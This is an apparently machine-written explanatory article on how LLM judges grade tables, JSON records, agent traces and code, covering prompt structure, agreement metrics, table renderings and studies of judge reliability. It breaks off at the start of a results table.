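# How Well Evaluator Models Handle Tables, Code and Rubrics

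## What an evaluator model reads and what it returns

An evaluator model, or LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that grades text against stated criteria. It reads the text, the criteria and any background material needed for grading, and returns a score, a label or a preference between alternatives. The text being graded, called the candidate, usually comes from another language model. It can be an essay, a chat reply, a table, a block of code or a JSON record (a set of named fields and their values).

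Before judges, researchers could pay human graders, who are slow and expensive, or run automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges as an attempt to combine the scale of these metrics with an expert's context-sensitive reading. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate and R is the result.

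Much now depends on R. Judges score benchmarks, including some about tables. *SleuthBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find hidden patterns in a dataset, relies partly on a judge to sort responses into correct, partial and incorrect. Developers also use judges to label and filter training data, and Gu and colleagues warn that a judge's errors can end up in the next model. Judges also act as guardrails, which screen text before it reaches a user. The AI company Mozilla.ai documents a guardrail called *Glider*, in which the developer sets a threshold and any text whose score reaches it counts as valid, so a wrong score can let a false statement through. Few researchers seem to check for this kind of error. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies using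 a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### The parts of a judge prompt

In the simplest setup, a judge's only input is its prompt, which software assembles from a template for each item. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt & Content Catalog* reprints the templates of several judges side by side. Their layouts differ, but most of the templates have the same parts.

An evaluator model first reads instructions that describe the job, then the data to be judged. The data are divided into fields: the input (the question or task that the candidate responds to), the context (documents or tables that the candidate should agree with), sometimes a reference answer already known to be good, and the output (the candidate). The prompt for Flow Judge, a small open judge, puts a pair of tags around each part, while the prompt for Prometheus, another open judge, uses headings. The labels matter because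 the judge must distinguish the evidence from the candidate it is grading. According to Patronus AI's model card, *Patronus GLIDER*, developers who use the judge GLIDER may rename its tags but should then state in the criterion exactly which tags they want graded.

The criteria usually have two layers, a pass criterion and a rubric. The pass criterion is a short statement or question that sets out what the candidate must satisfy. The rubric describes what earns each score, though elsewhere "rubric" can mean a list of requirements that the judge checks one by one. The last part of the input is the required output format. *GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) prints its template in full, and the template requires written reasoning, a list of the decisive phrases and one integer score.

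The format helps software extract the verdict from the reply. Gu and colleagues point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a simple extraction rule may catch only one of them. Some developers therefore force the reply into a fixed schema such as JSON, which guarantees valid syntax but may lower the quality of the answer.

### A worked example: quarterly revenue

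Suppose a company's revenue for three quarters stands in this table:

| Quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Q1 | 120 |
| Q2 | 150 |
| Q3 | 135 |

A language model has summarised the table in one sentence, and a judge has to grade the summary. The assembled prompt contains the following.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Grade the output against the pass criterion, using the rubric. |
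| Context | The revenue table |
| Output (the candidate) | "Revenue rose every quarter." |
| Pass criterion | "Is every statement about revenue supported by the table?" |
| Rubric | 0: the table fails to support at least one statement about revenue. 1: the table supports every statement about revenue. |
| Output format | Brief reasoning, then the score as a single integer |

The correct score is 0. A grader who works carefully gets there like this:

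1. Find the statements about revenue in the output. There is only one.
2. Turn it into comparisons that the table can settle: Q2 must exceed Q1, and Q3 must exceed Q2.
3. Look up the three figures, matching each to the quarter in its row.
4. Compare them. 150 is more than 120, so the first comparison holds. 135 is less than 150, so the second fails: revenue fell by 15.
5. Apply the criterion. It says "every statement", the only statement is false, and the rubric gives 0.

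(A pedant could add that the table has no figure for the quarter before Q1, so it cannot show a rise in Q1 either. On the ordinary reading the comparisons start at Q2, and the score is 0 on both readings.)

This is easy for a person, and a strong current model will probably get it right most of the time. It is still useful because each step can fail separately. A judge might stop after the first comparison, attach 150 to Q3, or accept the claim without checking it. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a study of models that misquote table data, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to detect the misquotations and found that even this model could be influenced by the response and miss them.

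A judge can also misread the table and return the correct score. If it misreads Q2 as 110, it finds a fall in Q2 and still returns 0. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* separately measures the equivalent case in question answering, where a model misquotes the table but gives the right answer. A single 0 on the revenue item is therefore weak evidence that the judge read the table correctly.

### Where structure enters

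In a structured input, layout or syntax carries part of the meaning. In a table, for example, a reader can tell that the number 135 belongs to Q3 only because it shares a row with that label. The same content can take several written forms, or renderings, such as Markdown, CSV (values separated by commas), JSON or HTML, and each uses different marks to tie the number to the quarter.

In the revenue example, the structured data is a table in the context, and the judge needs it to check a sentence of plain prose. This requires a kind of lookup that language models have handled badly in the past. *SleuthBench* cites work from 2024 in which models on their own were unreliable at finding a cell or retrieving a row, and for that reason it gave the 2026 models it tested a Python tool.

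The candidate can also have structure, as when a judge grades code or tables that software has extracted from PDF files. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) describes a judge that receives the true table and the extracted one and scores the match from 0 to 10. The judge has to align the two tables, which may be in different formats, before it can compare them.

Finally, the criteria also have structure. Even a 0/1 rubric maps descriptions to scores, and real criteria get more complicated. *TableVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, uses GPT-5-mini to check answers that fail an exact match and gives it a list of conditions. An answer of "713 thousand shares" should pass when the reference is 713, while 20 should fail when the reference is 2, even though the digit 2 appears in both. The direction of the scale can also vary, and Mozilla.ai's *Glider* page has a setting for rubrics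 in which a higher score means worse text. Misreading the criteria is arguably more dangerous than misreading a single table, because the judge may then get every item that uses the rubric wrong instead of just one.

### Grading schemes

The grading scheme is the form of judgement the judge gives. In pointwise grading, the judge receives one candidate and gives it a score, such as from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. In pairwise grading, it receives two candidates and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Binary grading offers two labels, such as yes and no or 1 and 0. The revenue example is a binary judgement of a single candidate. Any of these schemes can include a reference answer. For example, the Prometheus template in the *Prompt & Content Catalog* supplies a reference answer that scores 5 by definition, which fixes the top of the judge's scale.

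The choice of scheme changes what a verdict can reveal. A judge comparing "Revenue rose every quarter" with "Revenue rose in Q2 and fell in Q3" might prefer the second sentence because it is more specific, without checking the table. If both sentences were false, a pairwise judge with no tie option would still have to pick a winner. The order of the candidates can also affect the verdict. Li and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to run the judge twice with the candidates swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Some models need this much more than others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the first position's share of wins is from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

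Pointwise scores avoid the ordering problem but depend on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four numerical scales, then converted the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Most differences were small, but changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points.

### Measuring agreement with human labels

The standard way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with labels from people. For example, suppose human graders give a 0 to 20 of 100 summaries like the one above and a 1 to the other 80. The judge gives a 0 to 15, and the humans agree on 10 of those. The judge has therefore missed 10 unsupported summaries and wrongly failed 5 supported ones.

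| Measure | Computation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (10 + 75) / 100 = 0.85 | Share of verdicts that match the human label |
| F1 for the score 0 | 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 5 + 10) = 0.57 | Success at catching unsupported summaries, with a penalty for both misses and false alarms |
| Pearson correlation | 0.07 / (0.40 × 0.36) = 0.49 | Covariance over the product of the standard deviations: how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 to 1 |
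| Cohen's kappa | (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48 | Agreement beyond chance: 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect |

The 0.71 in the last row is the agreement expected by chance between two graders who assign 0s and 1s at these rates (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which matters when one label is common. A judge that ignored the table and always returned 1 would have an accuracy of 0.80 here but a kappa of 0.

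Pearson correlation doesn't show whether a judge consistently scores higher or lower than humans do. If humans score three answers 2, 3 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1 although every judge score is one point lower. This may be harmless when the scores are used to rank models, but it is a serious problem for a guardrail with a fixed threshold.

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chat responses, and report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Their figures match the invented ones above by coincidence. The agreement figure excludes items that the human graders called a tie. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so chance correction alone probably does not explain the whole gap between agreement and kappa.

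Two judges with the same accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer; for the judge in the table, that is 10 out of 15, or 67%. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, judges given the correct answer averaged 96.5% accuracy on 600 question-answer pairs. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56.1 points, while accuracy rarely changed much. The 96.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the "correct" label for 553 of the 600 pairs was the majority verdict of the judges being tested.

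### Why agreement on prose is not enough

Much of the early evidence for judges is their correlation with human scores on prose, such as news summaries. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object that researchers rarely ask which aspect of the human judgement the judge correlates with. This objection is especially serious for structured input. A judge could do well on summaries by rewarding grammatical sentences and a plausible tone, then approve "Revenue rose every quarter" for the same reasons, because such a test doesn't require it to match a number to its row.

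Some evidence suggests that agreement on one kind of material does not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose items include mathematics and coding and have objectively correct labels. MT-Bench scores are so close together that ranks shift easily, but the model's kappa also fell, from 0.465 to 0.283. Neither benchmark isolates tables. *FreshTab* (2025) tested the same Llama model as a judge of text that other models had written from tables, and found a moderate correlation of 0.53 with human graders. This result covers one older judge on one task, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that agreement needs to be measured on the material the judge will grade.

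Even a good agreement figure on tables would cover only the renderings in the test set. A judge also needs to be robust, which means keeping the right verdict when something irrelevant changes. If the revenue table is rewritten as CSV, or Q3 is listed first with its label attached, the correct score is still 0, and a robust judge returns 0 each time. What counts as irrelevant depends on the criterion. Under the prompt in *Beyond String Matching*, Markdown, HTML and plain text are all acceptable if no information is lost, but under a criterion such as "Is the output valid JSON?" only the format would matter.

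That definition needs the word "right" because a judge can be stable and still be wrong. The judge that always returns 1, for example, never changes its verdict. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly on repeated runs but still markedly preferred one position. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats consistency under equivalent conditions and alignment with human graders as separate quantities. A judge must also respond to changes that matter. If the Q3 figure becomes 165, revenue rises from each quarter to the next, and the correct score becomes 1. Rewriting the table as CSV tests invariance, and changing the Q3 figure tests sensitivity. The judge that always returns 1 would fail the invariance test because it is wrong both times, and the sensitivity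 test because it is wrong on the original table.

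## How judges read tables and records

A language model receives text as one sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A table has two dimensions, so software has to flatten it before a judge can read it as text. Usually the header row comes first, followed by each row of data from left to right.

Flattening a table separates the cells of each column, though it keeps each row together. In a table with c columns, a cell in data row r comes r × c cells after its header. In the revenue table, 135 comes 6 cells after "Revenue" (3 × 2), while in a table with 12 columns, a value in the 40th row comes 480 cells after its header. A language model can draw directly on any earlier token, so distance alone doesn't prevent it from matching a value to its header. But the column's name doesn't appear beside the value, so the judge has to work out that the value is,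 say, seventh in its row and that the seventh header is "Operating margin". If it skips one blank cell, it misplaces every later value in that row by one column.

Merged cells are a bigger problem, because Markdown, unlike HTML, cannot represent a header such as "Revenue" that spans two columns, "Domestic" and "Export". *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper) lists the workarounds found in the output of software that extracts tables from PDFs: repeating the value, joining the two header levels into one, or padding the table with empty cells. Padding is ambiguous, because an empty cell can then mean either "same as the neighbouring cell" or "no data".

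Flattening a table into text can also separate a row from its label. If the label "Europe" covers four rows on the page but appears only once in the flattened text, the other three rows begin with a blank, and the judge has to infer their region from an earlier row. Units are often in a header or caption rather than in the cells. If the caption reads "in € million" and the prompt template includes only the table, the judge has no basis for rejecting a claim that the company earned €135 in Q3, when the correct figure is €135 million.

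### One table in four renderings

Here is the revenue table from the earlier example in Markdown:

```
| Quarter | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Q1 | 120 |
| Q2 | 150 |
| Q3 | 135 |
```

In CSV:

```
Quarter,Revenue
Q1,120
Q2,150
Q3,135
```

In JSON, with one record per row:

```
[{"Quarter": "Q1", "Revenue": 120},
 {"Quarter": "Q2", "Revenue": 150},
 {"Quarter": "Q3", "Revenue": 135}]
```

And in HTML:

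```
<table>
<tr><th>Quarter</th><th>Revenue</th></tr>
<tr><td>Q1</td><td>120</td></tr>
<tr><td>Q2</td><td>150</td></tr>
<tr><td>Q3</td><td>135</td></tr>
</table>
```

To use the number 135, a judge needs two links, one to the quarter and one to the name of the quantity.

| Rendering | What ties 135 to Q3 | What ties 135 to "Revenue" |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | They share a line | Nothing nearby: the judge must match the second cell to the second header |
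| CSV | They share a line | Nothing nearby: the judge must count commas |
| JSON, by row | They share a pair of braces | The name stands directly before the value |
| HTML | They share a row element | Nothing nearby: the judge must match the second cell element to the second header element |

In CSV, the comma in a revenue of 1,350 splits the number into two cells unless quotation marks enclose it. Row-by-row JSON makes each value easy to identify but repeats every column name in every row.

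JSON can also store the table by column, as `{"Quarter": ["Q1", "Q2", "Q3"], "Revenue": [120, 150, 135]}`. This puts the three revenue figures side by side, which is convenient for checking "Revenue rose every quarter", but the judge has to count to the third place in both lists to learn that 135 belongs to Q3. The best rendering therefore depends partly on the criterion.

*Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (2023) found that results on simple structural tasks varied with the table's format, and that deliberately disturbing a table could raise or lower scores. The gap between formats may be smaller among newer models, at least for some formats. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) examined the internal workings of 16 models and reports that the differences between Markdown and HTML fell within the margin of uncertainty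 for most of them. It also found a common pattern across the models' layers: the early layers encode the table broadly, the middle layers pick out the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers amplify the content of those cells for the answer. This pattern describes models that answer questions about tables, whereas a judge often has to find the relevant cells from a claim that may be false.

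### Misreading a cell and failing at the comparison

A judge that accepts the claim "Revenue rose every quarter" when the table shows otherwise may have misread a cell or compared the figures incorrectly. Both errors lead to the same verdict, but formatting the table more clearly is more likely to help with misreading, while a calculator or code tool is more likely to help with comparison.

Three short questions can help a tester tell the cases apart: what value is in the third data row and second column, what the revenue was in Q3, and, with no table in the prompt, whether 135 is more than 150. A judge that answers all three correctly and still passes the sentence has probably failed to combine the steps, for example by overlooking the word "every".

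Several benchmarks test table reading separately. *Table Meets LLM* (Sui et al., 2023) tested models on basic operations such as retrieving a row or column. *SleuthBench* cites it as part of the evidence for its Python tool, but the models tested are now several generations old. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) used six probes that require the model to find a cell, row or column in an HTML table from Wikipedia by its absolute or relative position.

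*NeedleInATable* (2025) makes a more useful distinction for judges. Its 145,000 "cell locating" queries give a row and column number, while its 142,000 "cell lookup" queries ask for a cell by meaning, as in "What is the result on 20 August 1960". Neither kind requires a sum or a comparison, so a wrong answer can't be an arithmetic error. A judge mostly needs lookup, because candidate answers refer to "Q3" rather than "row 3". But locating queries test whether the model can follow the grid when it has no words to match.

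Harder questions require both lookup and arithmetic. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, gave five models questions about tables that ranged from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the tables grew, most visibly on averages and subtractions, and held steady only for GPT-4o-mini. The other four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An average over a longer table requires more lookups as well as a longer sum, so the result doesn't show whether lookup or arithmetic failed.

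*SleuthBench* comes closer to a separation because its six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, can use that tool instead of finding cells by eye. They answered 83.8% of questions about data-quality problems correctly, but only 41.9% of questions about how one variable affects another. Adding precomputed summaries and fitted effects raised the second figure to 68.0%, so a large part of the remaining difficulty lay in deciding what to compute. A judge usually has an easier job than these models, since the candidate's claim already names the variables to check. But it would face the same difficulty under a criterion such as "Does the report mention the most important pattern in the data?", because it would have to find the pattern first.

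### Grading an extracted table against the original

Horn and Keuper provide the most detailed measurement of how well judges grade a candidate that is itself a table. They used 518 pairs, each made up of an original table from a scientific paper and a version that a parser had extracted from a PDF. Three people rated each extraction from 0 to 10 on how well it preserved the values, the headers and the links between them, which gave 1,554 ratings. The raters differed by 1.2 points on average. Eight judges then scored the same pairs.

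The rival methods are rule-based metrics, the best known of which is TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity). TEDS turns both tables into HTML trees and computes 1 − d / max(|T₁|, |T₂|), where d is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other and |T₁| and |T₂| are the sizes of the trees. It penalises harmless changes in markup, yet the score barely changes when a lost decimal point turns 1.12 into 112, because only one character is different. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.68, and the best rule-based metric reached 0.70.

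All eight judges did better than that with the full prompt, which has them list up to five errors before giving a score. Horn and Keuper also tried the prompt without the list of errors, and a one-line prompt for only a rating of the match.

| Judge | Full prompt | No list of errors | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
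| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The figures are Pearson correlations with the mean human rating. Listing errors first made little difference to the strongest judges but a large difference to Gemma 4 26B, while Mistral Small did better without the list. Only one of the 24 combinations, DeepSeek-v3.2 without the list, scored below the best rule-based metric.

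To help the human raters spot small errors in large tables, the interface highlighted candidate differences that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Horn and Keuper argue that any advantage for Claude was small, because Gemma 4 31B, which had no part in the hints, came within 0.01 of it. That seems right, but if language models tend to notice the same differences, the hints could have pulled the human ratings towards all eight judges, and comparing the judges with one another wouldn't reveal this. The leading judges did agree with one another (0.93 to 0.95) more closely than the raters did (0.81 to 0.91), which Horn and Keuper attribute to a shared bias and advise against treating as truth. The tables came only from scientific papers, so the study didn't test financial reports or medical records.

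### Aligning two tables before comparing them

A direct judge matches and grades tables in one pass. If it pairs the wrong columns, every later comparison goes wrong, and the cause can't be seen in the final score. *TabXEval* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) separates matching and grading into two phases to avoid this.

Suppose the original is the revenue table, and the candidate has the header "Rev.", lists Q3 first, and gives its revenue as 153. TabXEval would go through these steps:

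1. It pairs all headers, rows and cells whose text matches exactly, such as "Quarter" and "Q3".
2. A language model extends the matches to abbreviations, synonyms and changes of structure such as merged columns. Here it pairs "Rev." with "Revenue".
3. From the alignment, the system counts missing and extra rows, columns and cells. Here there are none.
4. A language model compares the cells that match only partly and records the type and size of each difference. It can convert units first, for example from months to days. Here it records a numerical difference of 18.
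5. A formula combines the counts into a score and keeps the record of errors by cell.

The formula is Score = Σᵢ βᵢ (Σₑ αₑ fₑ / Nₑ) γ. The index i runs over missing, extra and partly matching information, and e runs over rows, columns and cells. With the weights β and α, a developer can, for example, treat a missing row as worse than an extra one. Nₑ is the number of rows, columns or cells in the original. Pancholi and colleagues define fₑ as the number of correct matches, which fits awkwardly with an outer sum over kinds of error. The factor γ is 1 if no cell matches partly. Otherwise it is a weight times |true value − candidate value| / candidate value.

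This last fraction is ten times as large when the candidate's figure is ten times too low as when it is ten times too high. If the true revenue is 135, an answer of 1,350 gives a fraction of 0.9, while an answer of 13.5 gives 9. A developer who cares about decimal errors would do better to read the list of cell errors than to rely on the total.

To test TabXEval, Pancholi and colleagues built TabXBench from 50 clean tables, each with five altered versions. The alterations cover 16 types of change, from misspellings to swapped data. In one experiment, two people filled in the rubric for each table and one of its altered versions. TabXEval's entries correlated with theirs at 0.997 for overall structure and 0.951 for cells. For a direct judge with the same rubric, the correlations were 0.306 and 0.406.

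The gap is striking, but part of it may come from the study's design. The annotators and the system filled in the same detailed form, and the annotators were among the paper's authors. Horn and Keuper deliberately gave their raters only a general criterion, so that agreement would not merely reflect a shared procedure. In Pancholi and colleagues' second experiment, people ranked the altered versions by quality, and TabXEval's rank correlation with them was a much lower 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the next-best methods. The advantage also depended on the model TabXEval used. The correlation was 0.44 with GPT-4o, 0.37 with Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.30 with Gemini, which was no better than the existing metrics.

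Pancholi and colleagues also plot each method's sensitivity (few errors missed) against its specificity (few false alarms). TabXEval scores high on both, and P-Score, a language model that rates the table from 0 to 10, comes close. On this evidence, TabXEval's clearest advantage over a simple judge is that it shows where the error is. It needs several model calls for each comparison and a correct table to compare with, which many applications don't have. It also has trouble with headers on more than one level, which Pancholi and colleagues suggest flattening beforehand, so that "Month" under "Release Date" becomes "Release Date.Month".

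### Using scores to steer repeated correction

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested whether a judge can help improve extracted tables as well as grade them. The judge scores a first attempt and lists its errors, a model revises the table, and the system keeps the version with the best score. The test used 476 tables from financial reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from mixed documents (OmniDocBench).

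Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted an image of each table into HTML. The same model then judged the HTML against the image, returning a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors, and used this feedback to revise the HTML. Each table went through seven revisions. The model was not given the correct HTML in either role. Kim used it only afterwards, to compute TEDS for every version.

Revision lowered average TEDS on the financial tables from 0.792 to 0.772, making 41.6% of the tables worse and 23.9% better. On the mixed documents, gains and losses almost cancelled out. A selector that always picked the best version would have gained 0.019 on the financial tables and 0.026 on the mixed documents. The judge's choices on the financial tables were worse on average than keeping the first attempt. On the mixed documents, they captured 20 to 28% of the possible gain, depending on how Kim broke ties.

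When two versions of a financial table differed, the judge still gave them the same score 49.1% of the time, and 42.2% of the time when the versions were at least 0.05 apart in TEDS. Judges that gave fewer ties didn't rank the versions any better. Kim also tested judges from other companies on fewer tables, and tried a pairwise format, but neither reliably beat a random choice.

This seems to contradict *Beyond String Matching*, where a preview version of the same Gemini model reached a correlation of 0.91. One difference is that Horn and Keuper's judges were given the correct table, while Kim's judge had to rely on its own standard for a good table, which sometimes conflicted with the dataset's conventions. In one example, the first attempt placed a section label in an ordinary cell, as the correct HTML did. The judge marked this as an error, and the generator changed the label to a merged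 header across the full width.

The other difference is statistical. A correlation over many tables mainly rewards a judge for telling good extractions from terrible ones. Choosing between versions requires it to rank near-identical candidates for the same table. These invented scores show how far apart the two abilities can be:

| Version | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Table A, first | 2 | 3 |
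| Table A, second | 3 | 2 |
| Table B, first | 5 | 6 |
| Table B, second | 6 | 5 |
| Table C, first | 9 | 10 |
| Table C, second | 10 | 9 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.94, yet the judge picks the worse version of every table. Horn and Keuper drew their pairs from parsers whose average scores ranged from 2.10 to 9.55, and such a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Kim's candidates, by contrast, were revisions of one another.

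Kim's study measures quality with TEDS, which agreed with people only moderately in Horn and Keuper's test, and it includes no human ratings. Some revisions that lowered TEDS may therefore have looked fine, or even better, to a reader. Kim accepts that conflicts of convention explain part of the gap, but replies that a version of TEDS that ignores cell text also fell. This is only a partial answer, because turning a label into a merged header changes the structural score too. The unstable scores are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on TEDS. With randomness set to its minimum, three scorings of the same input agreed exactly only 68.6% of the time.

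To find the source of the damage, Kim removed the judge's comments. The average loss did not change on the 99 tables that both runs completed, which suggests that a bare request to improve the table was enough to cause harm. Telling the model to keep the existing structure unless the image clearly called for a change cut severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%, but did not improve the average. For a developer with a similar pipeline, the cautious choice is to keep the first version unless firmer evidence than a judge's score, such as a check on row and column counts, supports the revision.

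### Grading conclusions drawn from a table

More often, the candidate is a statement about a table. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from collections of tables, reports that judges are highly accurate on simple insights but agree with experts only 67% of the time on complex ones. The original papers show that the two figures measure quite different things.

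The high figure comes from Wolff and Hulsebos, who built a test set of 350 answers to lookup questions. A model wrote half of the answers from the correct row of the table. It wrote the other half after the researchers had replaced the cell that held the answer with another value from the same column, so those answers sounded right but were wrong. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 99.2% of the incorrect ones (98% in the paper's running text).

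The judge's prompt contained the question, the answer and the correct value, but no table. The judge only had to decide whether, for example, "the population of Dawson City was 1,375" matches 1,375. This is still useful, because BERTScore, a metric that compares the meaning of two texts, scored that answer 0.83 and a wrong answer of 45,000 0.81. But it doesn't test whether the judge could have found 1,375 in the table itself.

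The 67% agreement figure comes from a pilot experiment in *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2024). Human experts and GPT-4 rated answers to 119 open-ended data-analysis questions from 0 to 3, using the same criteria. The experts and GPT-4 gave the same rating to 66.4% of GPT-4's answers, 68.9% of GPT-3.5's and 65.5% of a specialised model's, an average of 66.9%. With 357 ratings, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way.

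Exact agreement on a four-point scale is harder to reach than a correct yes or no, and a disagreement between 2 and 3 counts as much as one between 0 and 3. The 67% and the 95.8% also come from different judges, and Wolff and Hulsebos's judge had a single correct value to match. Complexity may well explain some of the gap, since a question about outliers or correlations often has several defensible answers, but this comparison can't show how much. Results from a 2023 version of GPT-4 are also a poor guide to what current judges can do.

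Hu and colleagues responded by removing the need for a judge. They had GPT-4 rewrite each question with added constraints, such as which statistical test to use and how many decimals to report, so that only one answer was correct. They then checked the answers by exact match. This works well for benchmarks but is less useful for grading free-form reports, where the choice of method also needs grading.

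### JSON records and agent traces

JSON records raise a further problem because they can be nested. Take this invented record:

```
{"company": "Northfield",
 "revenue": {"unit": "EUR million",
             "Q1": 120, "Q2": 150, "Q3": 135, "Q4": null}}
```

Suppose a language model summarises a company record as "Northfield's revenue was €135 million in Q3 and fell to zero in Q4." To check the Q3 figure, the judge has to follow a path from the company to "revenue" and then to "Q3", and get the unit from a neighbouring field. The record's value for Q4 is `null`, which normally marks a missing value rather than zero. The Q4 claim would also lack support if the record had no "Q4" field, but the judge would have to notice that the field was missing. Developers can remove some of this ambiguity by stating in the prompt how to read empty values. Wolff and Hulsebos, for example, told their judge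 that an answer of "None" means that the value could not be found in the table.

Another remedy is to split the text into single claims and check each separately. The sentence about Northfield contains two claims, and a judge that grades it whole may accept the false one because the other is correct. Gomm and colleagues describe a benchmark by Seo and colleagues (2025) that splits reports based on tables in this way. Splitting doesn't guarantee a good check, though. TabEval is a metric that turns whole tables into short statements and tests whether one set implies the other. In Pancholi and colleagues' test, it had a slightly negative correlation (−0.04) with the human rankings and often missed small differences in numbers or units.

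Agent traces are long, and the data in them can change between steps. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools, and its trace is a log of the code it ran, the output it got back and the messages it wrote. Suppose an agent has to find out whether revenue rose every quarter. Its code fails to read the Q2 figure and silently replaces it with 0. The agent then finds a fall from 120 to 0 and answers "No". That happens to be correct, so a judge that grades only the answer would pass it. To find the fault, a judge has to read the trace and keep track of how the data changes, because the table the agent analysed in step 3 differs from the one it loaded in step 1.

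Gomm and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they reviewed grade only the final output. A few examine the steps. KramaBench checks whether an analysis contains certain key operations, and DAComp tracks how an error in one step affects the steps that depend on it. BLADE uses a language model to convert the agent's code into a chain of standard operations, such as filtering or grouping, and compares that chain with a reference. The conversion can introduce errors, and experts have to prepare the reference steps for each task. BLADE can also execute the operations and compare the intermediate columns they produce. In the revenue example, this would reveal the 0 in Q2, so a judge would not have to infer it from the log.

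## How judges assess code

A judge that grades code without running it has to work out from the text what the program would do. This Python function should return True only if revenue rose from each quarter to the next:

```python
def rose_every_quarter(revenue):
    # Compare each quarter with the one before it
    for i in range(1, len(revenue) - 1):
        if revenue[i] <= revenue[i - 1]:
            return False
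    return True
```

For the figures 120, 150 and 135 it should return False, but it returns True. A careful reader can find out why by tracing the loop:

1. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so 120, 150 and 135 have positions 0, 1 and 2.
2. The list has three items, so `len(revenue) - 1` is 2.
3. `range(1, 2)` contains only the number 1, because `range` leaves out its upper limit.
4. The loop compares 150 with 120, finds a rise and ends.
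5. The function returns True without ever looking at 135.

This is an off-by-one error. The programmer subtracted 1 from a limit that `range` already excludes, and deleting `- 1` repairs the function.

Tracing one input is not enough to show that code is correct, because correct code has to work on every permitted input. The faulty function gives the right answer for 120, 110, 135 (False) and for 120, 150, 165 (True). It fails only when revenue rises until the last quarter and then stops rising. A judge therefore has to find an input that breaks the program, or a good reason to believe that none exists.

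The text also offers easier things to go by. The function's name and comment both describe the intended behaviour, and the layout is tidy, so a judge that relied on them would approve the function. Yet a programmer could rename it `f`, call the list `qzLmVx` and delete the comment, and the function would return exactly the same results. (Layout needs more care, since indentation has meaning in Python.)

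### Superficial changes to a program

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much details like these affect a judge's verdicts. They collected 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). Each problem came with one correct human solution and one that gave wrong answers, making 2,000 programs in all. After removing the original comments, they asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to reason step by step and label each program correct or incorrect. They then repeated the test with one superficial change at a time.

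Four of the six changes only add comments, which have no effect when the program runs. For the fifth, a script replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters. The sixth adds a function that the program never calls, taken from an unrelated problem. Moon and colleagues compiled every altered program. A language model wrote the comments describing the wrong task, so three of the researchers also checked that the model hadn't changed the code. Compiling doesn't prove that an altered program behaves like the original, but changes this simple seem unlikely to alter its behavior by accident.

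The table gives GPT-4o's results on Python. The last column is the average size of the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all six judges and five languages.

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Average shift, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
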